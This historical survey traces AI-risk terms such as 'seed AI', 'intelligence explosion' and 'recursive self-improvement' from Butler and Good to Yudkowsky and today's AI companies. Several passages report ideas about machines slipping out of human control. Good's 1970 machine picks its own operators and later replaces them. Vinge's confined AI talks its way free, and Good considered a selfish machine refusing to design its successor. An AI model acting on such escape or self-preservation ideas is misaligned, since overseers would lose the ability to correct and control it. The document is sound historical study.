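# Origins of the vocabulary of AI risk: friendly AI, seed AI, unfriendly AI and the control problem

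## The ideas and words in use before 1998

The vocabulary of AI risk is the set of terms that researchers and policymakers use for the danger that very capable artificial intelligence could pose to humanity. A small circle of writers supplied much of it between 1998 and 2014, first on email lists and self-published web pages and later in books. Their terms include "seed AI", an AI designed from the start to understand and improve its own design, and "recursive self-improvement", in which each gain also makes the system better at achieving the next. They used "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, and "unFriendly AI" for one that lacks that safeguard but need not be hostile. "The control problem" is the question of how anyone could control what a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would do. Since about 2014,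 "alignment", now the usual name for getting AI systems to pursue intended or good goals, has replaced most of these terms.

The ideas are much older than the terms. By 1960, writers had already asked in print whether a machine could become cleverer than its makers, whether it could then improve itself, and whether its goals would match theirs. They used other names for these ideas or didn't name them at all.

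### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) is a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had appeared four years earlier, and Butler applied its ideas to levers, watches and steam engines. He proposed that machines form a new kingdom after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and that usefulness to man shapes them as natural selection shapes animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote. People were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would one day serve machines as intellect has served the human race. Man would then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be well fed and kindly treated. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine of every sort. It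 is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, because the letter also describes a pocket watch as a "little animal".

Butler's machines surpass their makers, but people still design each new generation, and Butler placed any change in that far in the future. His machines also have no aims that could clash with ours. He gave them the contentment of a spirit "that knows no wants", and they become supreme because people keep finding them useful.

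Electronic computers made the question less fanciful. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing imagined keeping the machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even if that worked, Turing thought, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He had no special word for such a machine or for the moment when it overtook us.

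### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took some years to find the words. In a 1951 book review he wrote that a machine would probably pass from man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Only near the end did he suppose that someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and had put it to work designing a better one. He said that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody would need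 to work.

Good thought that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He gave one sentence of advice: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

He also thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near some critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Good therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. A similar worry and remedy appear in later disputes about the speed of an AI "takeoff".

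Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good wrote that an "explosive development in science" would follow, by which he meant one far faster than anything in the history of any science, and he guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time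 to make progress on them. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

The famous version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument is short:

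1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps follow from the definition, but the third needs more support than Good gave it. Showing that a machine can design a better one does not show how much better the new machine would be or how long each round would take, and a series of ever smaller improvements would hardly count as an explosion. Good offered no rate of growth, though later writers on self-improvement tried to find one.

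In a line that people still quote, Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how to make a machine docile. The safeguard is odd, because the machine's makers would need its cooperation before they knew how to control it.

Good's paper presents the machine as something humanity needs, so it should not be read as an alarm. It begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good also estimated the machine's value. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times that, or one "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He was joking, but he meant the uncertainty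 seriously, because the same machine might help the human race to survive indefinitely or make it redundant.

Good's wording for the remedy changed over time. In 1959 the machines were to have the aim of serving human beings, in 1962 they were to be "properly 'motivated'", and in 1965 the machine had to be docile. He returned to motivation in 1970, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) reprints in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. Good reported that some people thought it was enough to be ready to switch off the power. He replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

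### Wiener's warning and the slave paradox

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which he had helped found. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers have not put in. He cited checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that such machines were already beyond the fully effective control of their makers.

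Much of his article concerns speed. In principle people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but the understanding can come too late to be useful. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His other examples come from stories in which magic grants a wish literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed his son.

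Wiener drew from these examples the warning that later writers on AI risk quote most often. He said that anyone who uses a machine that nobody can effectively interfere with once it is running must first make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a mere "colorful imitation" of it. None of his machines is hostile or cleverer than a person. To do harm, the bottle factory needs only to be fast and to follow a badly chosen instruction. Because Wiener's warning does not depend on superhuman intelligence, it applies even if Good was wrong about the intelligence explosion.

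A second argument in the article does depend on intelligence. Wiener wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is also "self-contradictory". An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suggested that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. Similarly, he argued, as machines improved, they would come closer to the dominance that Butler had foreseen.

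Later writers call this argument the "slave paradox", a phrase Wiener did not use in his article. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi used it in his 1974 article "Can Robots Be Moral?". He described the paradox as the wish to build machines with "two diametrically opposed traits", independence and subservience, and considered how to escape it. One could build all our goals into the robot so that it would seek nothing else, but this would require exact knowledge of everything we want, now and in every future contingency. Versenyi did not think an overriding rule would help either. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, forbids a robot to harm a human being, but to obey it the robot must already know what is good or bad for people in any situation. Only a machine made like a human throughout would be sure to know that as well as a human does, and such a robot would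 be much less useful.

Versenyi's argument is stronger against complete safety than against tolerable safety, because people help one another without an exact list of each other's needs in all possible futures. Still, he saw that obeying a simple rule requires knowing human values, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom faced the same difficulty a generation later.

### Vinge's Singularity

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the subject "Singularity", its most successful word before 1998. In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), he argued that creating greater-than-human intelligence would begin a period of change that people could not foresee. He adopted much of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, but was gloomier about where it might lead. He thought that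 if people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, one possible result was the "physical extinction of the human race".

Vinge doubted that confinement would work. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Confinement had the same weakness as Turing's power switch. Like Good in 1970, Vinge expected the machine to talk its way past the people in charge of it.

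The term "Singularity" covered more than machines. Vinge's essay listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise: artificial intelligence, the amplification of human intelligence, growth out of the Internet, and biology. The term referred to the point beyond which people can no longer predict what will happen. It did not cover what the new minds would want or how anyone should build them.

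The looseness of the term "singularity" became plain in an email debate in September 1998, from which a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) survives. The economist Robin Hanson had tried to focus the discussion by holding everyone to Vinge's own concept. Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress less understandable than those of the past. He said the future might hold no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" or a "soft takeoff". He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely, and ranked second the possibility that people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that companies already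 made things beyond any one person's grasp, so in a sense the Singularity had already happened. Anyone who wanted to discuss how to build a particular kind of AI and make it safe needed narrower terms.

### The Extropians, SL4 and the Singularity Institute

That debate took place on the Extropians' email list, which opened in 1991. Its subscribers were the first to read much of the later vocabulary. The Extropians were a loose movement of technological optimists who gathered from the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*. They made up the name as an opposite to "entropy". Most were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and many had strong libertarian leanings. They discussed life extension, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and digital money.

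One of its contributors in 1998 was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who turned 19 during the debate over Vinge. He had not attended high school or college, and had been publishing essays on the Singularity on his own website. At the time he wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's analysis as resting on "a few big wins", meaning a few great insights, whereas Hanson expected AI to need a long accumulation of small ones.

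Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher in his mid-twenties who was working on his doctorate in London, was also part of this world. Hanson's posts mention Bostrom's ideas about nanotechnology and uploading (running a human mind on a computer). In 1998 Bostrom published the paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and started the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book made "the control problem" a standard phrase. In 1998 hardly any institutions worked on AI risk, and neither man had the backing of one.

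Around 2000 Yudkowsky started an email list called SL4, for people who wanted to discuss the Singularity without first having to defend the idea. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale on which he had ranked ideas about the future by how alarming a newcomer would find them. In the same year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that intended to build advanced AI itself, with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Burden and colleagues, the institute only later moved from trying to create such a system to working on the dangers, though they can't date the change exactly. They date its renaming as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to 2012, but the institute announced the new name in January 2013.

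Because all this happened on a small scale, Yudkowsky could coin a term in an essay, use it on both lists the same week and soon find it in other people's posts, without an editor or reviewer having seen it.

### How to date a coinage

Decades can separate an idea, the first surviving use of a word for it, and the word's rise to popularity. Burden and colleagues, for example, credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the first use of "singularity", in the 1950s, and Vinge's 1993 essay with making the word popular. The evidence for von Neumann's use is second-hand. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him in a tribute published in 1958, after von Neumann's death.

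Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper, the usual date given for its origin, but the idea has earlier sources. Burden and colleagues trace both the idea and the phrase to that paper, yet in the sentence that introduced the phrase, Good cited his own pieces of 1951, 1959 and 1962. The 1959 piece contains the word "explosion", but the full phrase does not yet appear in the 1962 article. Even earlier, in 1949 lectures quoted by Muehlhauser, von Neumann said that machines building machines could become "explosive" above a certain level of complexity.

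Good's paper was printed in 1965, but he based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. He may have used the phrase aloud at any point in that period. A first attested use is the earliest surviving document in which anyone has found a term, so it gives only the latest possible date for the coinage. The same caution applies to the "slave paradox". Versenyi put the phrase in quotation marks, so he may have taken it from some other work by Wiener.

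Modern summaries can also mislead, because their headings often put new words over old texts. Muehlhauser files Good's lecture of 1959 under "the need for human-friendly goals for machine superintelligence". Good wrote of "the aim of serving human beings", and "friendly" in this sense is Yudkowsky's word from some forty years later. The two ideas also differ, since a machine could be good for people without being their servant. Butler's letter likewise appears under "existential risk", a term that Bostrom made current in the 2000s. History of Information's web entry on the 1965 paper, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, gives Good's idea the name that Vinge popularised. Such labels help a reader see that two authors had the same thought, but they are not evidence of when a word came into use.

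The main difficulty in tracing the terms of the late 1990s is the Extropians archive. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, and that it would be nearly impossible to get the permission needed from everyone involved to open them. A week later Wei Dai, a programmer from those circles, posted a searchable copy of the public archive and noticed that it included posts from 1996 and 1997. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. Before Dai posted his copy, the archive's site had blocked search engines, so a web search for an early use would have missed everything in the archive.

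The correction narrows the gap but does not close it. The list opened in 1991, and there is no public record of roughly its first five years. In a September 1998 post, Vinge used "hard takeoff" without explanation, as if readers already knew the phrase. The surviving posts may not show where they had learned it.

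## Seed AI, 1998 to 2001

The origin of "seed AI" is better documented than that of "hard takeoff". The first attested use is in a post to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998, during the debate over Vinge's Singularity. In the post, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a web document about how to program a mind more capable than a human one. The document was about half finished, at 210 kilobytes. Its four alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". ("Power" is Vinge's word, in his fiction, for a superintelligent being.) Yudkowsky didn't explain "seed AI" in the post, but the document's contents list includes a section on it.

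The document grew out of Yudkowsky's disagreement with Max More, who expected human-level AI but doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would follow at once. In a companion essay, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky explained that he had begun by listing the properties of a self-improving program that would settle the question, then realised that the list needed its own page.

Other subscribers soon picked up the term. Late in 1998, Billy Brown asked on the list why anyone should build a seed AI, without defining it. Rob Harris, another subscriber, later called it "crap" to talk of seed AI as a "nemesis of humanity", arguing that the idea was only an analogy with the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* on 24 November 1999 that he had invented the term and that Harris had misunderstood it.

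Harris answered that he had seen the term "seed AI" about eight months earlier on a philosophy list, where he took it for a flashy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software. In *Re: seed AI* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that he had published the term before then, though the artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. The dates support him, since Harris saw the term in about March 1999, half a year after Yudkowsky's announcement. Nobody can now tell whether the philosophers borrowed the term or came up with it independently, but Yudkowsky's use is the earlier one on record.

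A rewritten version followed on 18 May 2000. *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) presented it as a guide to building a "self-improving or 'seed' AI" and added, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, his notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, Yudkowsky wrote "self-modifying" instead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later distinguished the two terms in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), explaining that a virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving.

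In 2001 the Singularity Institute published a successor to the document, "General Intelligence and Seed AI", which the Alignment Forum's wiki lists among its references. The phrase "seed AI", which had appeared in a joking subtitle less than three years earlier, was now in the title of the institute's main technical paper.

### How a seed AI would work

Yudkowsky's post of November 1999 gives the core of the design, and *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000), his strategy for bringing superintelligence about, fills it in:

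1. Programmers write a first AI that is less intelligent than a person.
2. They give it access to its own source code.
3. The AI comes to understand that code, including what each part is for.
4. It rewrites the code, and eventually its whole architecture, so as to become more intelligent.
5. It then redesigns itself again with the added intelligence, and goes on until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can design nanotechnology.

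The third step is the hard one, because a program can read a file that contains its own text without understanding it. Yudkowsky's answer was the "domdule", or domain module, a part of the AI specialised for one subject. A domdule would represent its subject in data structures, notice simple facts about it, connect those facts with goals, and finally invent designs to meet a goal. For a seed AI the crucial domdule was the one for source code, which he compared to the part of the brain that handles vision. He argued that people have no such organ for code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter who fills in a picture one pixel at a time. An AI with a "codic cortex" could be a better programmer than its makers while being less intelligent in general.

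Yudkowsky expected even the starting program, the "seed", to need a "tremendous amount" of brilliant coding and design, and he rejected the hope that a few simple principles and plenty of hardware would be enough. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He denied that it was a way around the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement would bring little until the system had some intelligence to apply to the task.

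The 2002 paper also describes stages in how the programmers and the AI share the work. At first the AI is no more useful than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Next it improves a few of its own components, but not enough to speed up the project. Then it takes over a significant part of the work, while the programmers still supply the creativity. In the last stage Yudkowsky listed, both make the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are still better at it. He left out the obvious next stage, in which the AI overtakes them, and remarked that the subject was taboo among AI researchers.

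Whether such a process takes off depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. *Singularity Analysis* relates three quantities: the AI's computing power, its efficiency in using that power, and the intelligence that results. Greater intelligence lets the AI improve its code, which raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again. Suppose that a first gain of size *g* leads to a second gain *r* times as large, the second to a third in the same proportion, and so on. The total is then

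*g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + *r*³*g* + …

If *r* is less than 1, the sum never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*) and the AI stalls. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink. Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the point at which each increase in intelligence produces another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going.

Yampolskiy's example illustrates the first case. Someone takes a program that optimises other programs for speed and runs it on its own code. The program might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. With those figures *r* is 0.15, and the total gain stays under 25 per cent.

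Yudkowsky thus supplied a condition that Good's argument had lacked, though he had no way to measure *r*. He guessed that the AI would stall until it understood its own architecture and then "go all the way". He also granted that More might be right that, since all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, that level might be a barrier for machines too. But he replied that a biological process much cruder than human intelligence wires the human brain, so the human level is little evidence of where a mind that could rewrite itself would stop. This is a fair reason to doubt More's barrier, but it doesn't support the guess about architecture, to which Yudkowsky himself attached "no great force".

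### Eurisko and the question of what counts as better

The nearest example of a working seed AI was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University around 1980. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had used hundreds of hand-written heuristics (rules of thumb) to alter small pieces of code in search of interesting mathematical concepts. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) wrote that AM eventually failed because it could not discover new heuristics. He therefore designed Eurisko to apply its heuristics to one another as well as to the problem it was given. Eurisko did well at the complex war game *Traveller* and at designing computer chips, according to its entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

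In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He considered it the only attempt anyone had made at a true artificial mind, and found this comforting because it meant the field had no long history of failure to explain. This conclusion depends on excluding every project he thought too narrow to count.

Eurisko also fell short of Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI. It could change its heuristics but, as *Singularity Analysis* acknowledges, could not program itself for a new domain, so people had to supply each new subject. By 2002 Yudkowsky conceded that the published results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated". Outsiders could not check them because Lenat had not released the code. According to LessWrong's entry, the code was found in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory only after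 Lenat's death in 2023.

Yudkowsky used Eurisko as his main example when a subscriber named Emlyn O'Regan questioned the whole idea of seed AI. In June 1999 O'Regan had asked what environment a seed AI would need, such as a simple simulated space or the full complexity of vision and language. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, answered that code already gave an AI a richer environment than any human had seen. A few weeks later O'Regan replied that an AI needs some definition of "optimal" to optimise itself, and he thought this standard had to lie outside the code. He wrote that making your code better at making your code better had an "unfortunately circular and empty feel".

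Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Seed AI*, replied that the circle looks empty only when described in general terms. A real system would have many parts with different jobs, and one could judge each part by how well it did its job. Eurisko, for instance, could apply the heuristic "examine nearby cases" to the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" and get the new and specific idea "investigate cases close to extremes". He concluded that the subproblems of self-optimisation were varied enough that the AI needed no other kind of problem, although other problems would help.

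His example doesn't support that conclusion. He said Eurisko's heuristics escaped sterility because the program was also optimising them "for all sorts of other problems", and those problems are the outside standard O'Regan had asked for. Whether a fleet of ships wins the game doesn't depend on how the program rates its own heuristics. By 2002 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards O'Regan's position, since he expected a young AI to work on small parts of itself against clear performance measures "supplied by the programmers".

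The difficulty returns once the AI has outgrown those measures. Yampolskiy observed that a change that helps a general-purpose system in one area may harm it in another, so it becomes hard to tell whether the new version is better. He suggested using intelligence tests for machines as an approximate measure, but these are also an external standard.

### Hopes and interim goals

For Yudkowsky, "seed AI" was a hopeful term. A seed is small and planted on purpose, so the metaphor suggested that a few people could start something enormous. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target date for completing the project and preferred 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely dates, because he believed that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and that only a superintelligence, developed from a seed AI, could prevent this. After the Singularity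 Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that his improved understanding of seed AI might allow a small private team to do what he had thought would take a whole industry.

He had no comparable fear of the AI itself. In the exchange with Harris, he wrote that he certainly wasn't worrying about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. Brown was more worried. He agreed that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a system that rewrites itself, but he took this as a reason not to build one, and called doing so "*extremely* dangerous". He proposed instead a program without self-awareness that could write and modify other software. He thought it would improve more slowly, but that people could have it sooner and use it as a tool.

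Yudkowsky based his confidence on a part of "Coding a Transhuman AI" headed "Interim Goal Systems". Next to it was a "Prime Directive", which Damien Broderick, an Australian writer and critic, quoted on the list: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The AI was to work out for itself what was worth doing, without its programmers telling it what to want, and to act on interim goals in the meantime.

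Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, explained the mechanism to Nick Bostrom. The AI starts with no goals and considers two possibilities: that something has value, with an unknown probability *p*, and that nothing does. If nothing has value, every action is as good as every other, and that possibility contributes nothing to the comparison between them. For any two actions A and B,

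difference in expected value = *p* × (value of A − value of B) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

As long as *p* is above zero, its value doesn't affect which action ranks highest. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without first settling whether anything does. It doesn't yet know what matters, so its first interim goals would be to think about the question and learn more.

The argument shows that doubt about whether anything matters need not paralyse a reasoner who already cares about value, but not that a program would care, or that what it found valuable would include human beings. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. *Singularity Analysis* gives a "moderate probability" to the outcome in which a superintelligence becomes certain that life is meaningless, loses its interim goals and becomes inactive. He set this possibility aside because, if life were meaningless, nothing anyone did would matter.

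Several people on the list objected to the Prime Directive. Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, thought it showed "a touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency" and asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI Prime Directive*, replied that this was no reason to "throw in all the coercions we want". Michael Lorrey suggested a single rule of long-term rational self-interest, which he expected to lead to moral behaviour. In another reply under the same heading, Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong". He wrote that there should be no basic rules, whether to serve humans, oneself or even the truth, and that an imposed rule would drive the AI insane. When a subscriber asked about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics the following July, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: benevolent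 or disinterested AIs*, referred him to the same pages.

Bostrom's objection was the hardest to answer. He argued that if there is an objective morality and a superintelligence would discover it, giving the AI respect for human rights as a starting value would do no harm, because the AI could correct the value later if it proved mistaken. Bostrom left unstated the point that makes his proposal persuasive, which is that people would be very glad to have included the value if there is no such morality. Yudkowsky said he could live with the arrangement, though he feared a clash between the imposed goals and the interim ones. Within a few years he had given up the view of morality that interim goals depended on.

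The engineering optimism lasted longer. In February 2002, in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making it Friendly, which was now part of the definition of "seed AI".

### The word and the concept

Reference works credit Yudkowsky with "seed AI", but readers have disputed what the credit covers. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky had really come up with the concept, and pointed to Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Ventus* (2000). In the novel, researchers build a machine that can build a smarter one, and godlike intelligences called the Winds grow from seeds sent to another planet. Another reader searched the novel for "seed AI" and did not find it. *Ventus* appeared two years after "Coding a Transhuman AI" was announced, so Yudkowsky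 has priority over Schroeder.

Some earlier scientists have a better claim to the idea of seed AI than Schroeder does. In 1950 Turing proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, but his machine would learn without redesigning itself. Good's "baby" machine of 1962 is much closer, since it was meant to design a successor or improve itself. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off "a rapid evolutionary process", as the machine improved "both itself and its model of itself". The passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, contains most of the later steps of Yudkowsky's design.

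On his website, Yudkowsky credits Good with the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself. This is generous, since Good's 1965 paper describes machines designing other machines rather than rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky added a proposal to start with a weak but general AI, built specifically to understand its own code and given a special sense for code before anything else. He coined the term "seed AI" and drew up a particular design, but the concept of a machine that improves itself from a modest beginning was at least 36 years old.

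### Decline

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper, a late academic use of the term, has "seed AI" in its title but refers to self-improving software in its abstract and keywords. LessWrong has an entry called *Seed AI*, but it is not well maintained. As of October 2026, it still listed the Singularity Institute among the organisations trying to build a seed AI, more than 13 years after the institute changed its name. The entry's revision history shows that an editor noticed the problem and tagged the page as needing an update.

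In March 2026, Wikipedia redirected "Seed AI" to *Recursive self-improvement*. That article describes a "seed improver", a language model with enough programming ability to begin improving itself. "Seed" survives as a label for the first version in a series, but companies that pursue the idea tend to use other words. The full title of *Recursive Superintelligence* (2026), in which the investment firm GV explains its backing of a start-up whose system is to "actively rewrite its own codebase", uses "self-improving AI". The start-up had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, so the term's decline doesn't reflect a loss of interest in the idea.

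A better explanation is that AI developed along a route that Yudkowsky had ruled out. He expected people to design a mind piece by piece, so that someone reading its source code could in principle find its abilities there. A modern language model gets its abilities from training on vast amounts of data, and they are stored in billions of numerical settings that no one wrote. The code that defines and trains the model is comparatively short. A model that read this code would find out how it was trained but very little about how it works. An early version of the LessWrong entry anticipated this problem, saying that self-rewriting might be much harder for neural networks than for a system built for the purpose.

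The seed metaphor is also wrong about scale, because today's starting point is already a huge and costly system. Improvement now usually means training a new model, which is closer to Good's machines designing their successors than to a program editing itself. Yampolskiy called the process in which people and software improve AI together "indirect" recursive improvement, and he thought a limited form of it was already happening in 2015.

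In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence, and programming did become one of the first skilled trades in which AI systems excelled. These systems learned to program from code that people had written, without the hand-built "codic cortex" he had thought they would need.

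## Recursive self-improvement, from mailing lists to AI companies

The term "recursive self-improvement", which describes what a "seed AI" would do, has lasted much better than "seed AI" itself. AI companies now use it in research reports, job advertisements and risk policies, often shortened to "RSI". They seldom mean what Yudkowsky meant, a program that edits its own source code.

### From "self-enhancement" to "recursive self-improvement"

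In 1998 Yudkowsky called the process "self-enhancement". The contents list he posted that September has a section called "Self-enhancement and domino enhancement", and one of the document's alternative titles was "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". He used the verb strictly and did not apply it to the human brain, which, once formed, cannot rewrite the process that wired it. In a post of the same evening, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, wrote that the brain "doesn't self-enhance, only self-optimize a prehuman subsystem".

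Yudkowsky was using the word "recursive" by February 2002, when he wrote on the SL4 list about "recursively self-enhancing" minds. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also from 2002, he included "recursive self-improvement" in his definition of seed AI. The phrase was established a few years later. In a chapter drafted around 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to suspect that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast. Good deserves credit for the idea, but because Yudkowsky cited Good's 1965 paper directly after the phrase, a reader could easily mistake the wording for Good's too.

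*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, includes a dated list of such terms. Its earliest entry for "recursive self-improvement" is Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization*, which it lists under 2007, the year the paper appeared as a book chapter. Yudkowsky wrote the paper in 2002.

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a rival claim. In conference slides, he called his 1987 diploma thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" (Schmidhuber 2017). The thesis applies genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by varying them and keeping the ones that do best. In Schmidhuber's design, one level evolves programs that solve a problem, a second evolves better ways of evolving those programs, a third evolves better versions of the second, and so on.

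This gives Schmidhuber a serious claim to the idea, 11 years before "Coding a Transhuman AI", but a weaker claim to the phrase. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming lists the work as "Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning". *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) calls a later method, which Schmidhuber ran on toy problems including a simple maze, "incremental self-improvement". The 2017 slides also apply the label "RSI" to Good's 1965 remarks, so they are poor evidence of what anyone called the idea at the time. Yudkowsky is the most likely source of the phrase in its present sense, but "recursive" and "self-improvement" were both ordinary words in computing, and someone may well have joined them before he did.

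### What "recursive" adds

A student who learns good study habits gets better at learning, but nobody expects this kind of self-improvement to cause an intelligence explosion. On the SL4 mailing list in February 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel contrasted a mind like the human one, which can change its high-level habits of thought but not its basic machinery, with a mind that could alter or replace its own neurons.

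Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an outside process that is already powerful works on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. His examples were human evolution, where natural selection made the improvements, and the growth of human culture, where brains of roughly constant design made them. In the strong kind, the process improves itself, so each gain also contributes to the next round of improvement.

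Both of his examples of weak self-improvement had grown roughly exponentially. He warned against assuming that a strongly self-improving mind would improve at least that fast early on, or that it would improve no faster later. The word "recursive" describes where the improvement comes from, so a process can be recursive at any speed.

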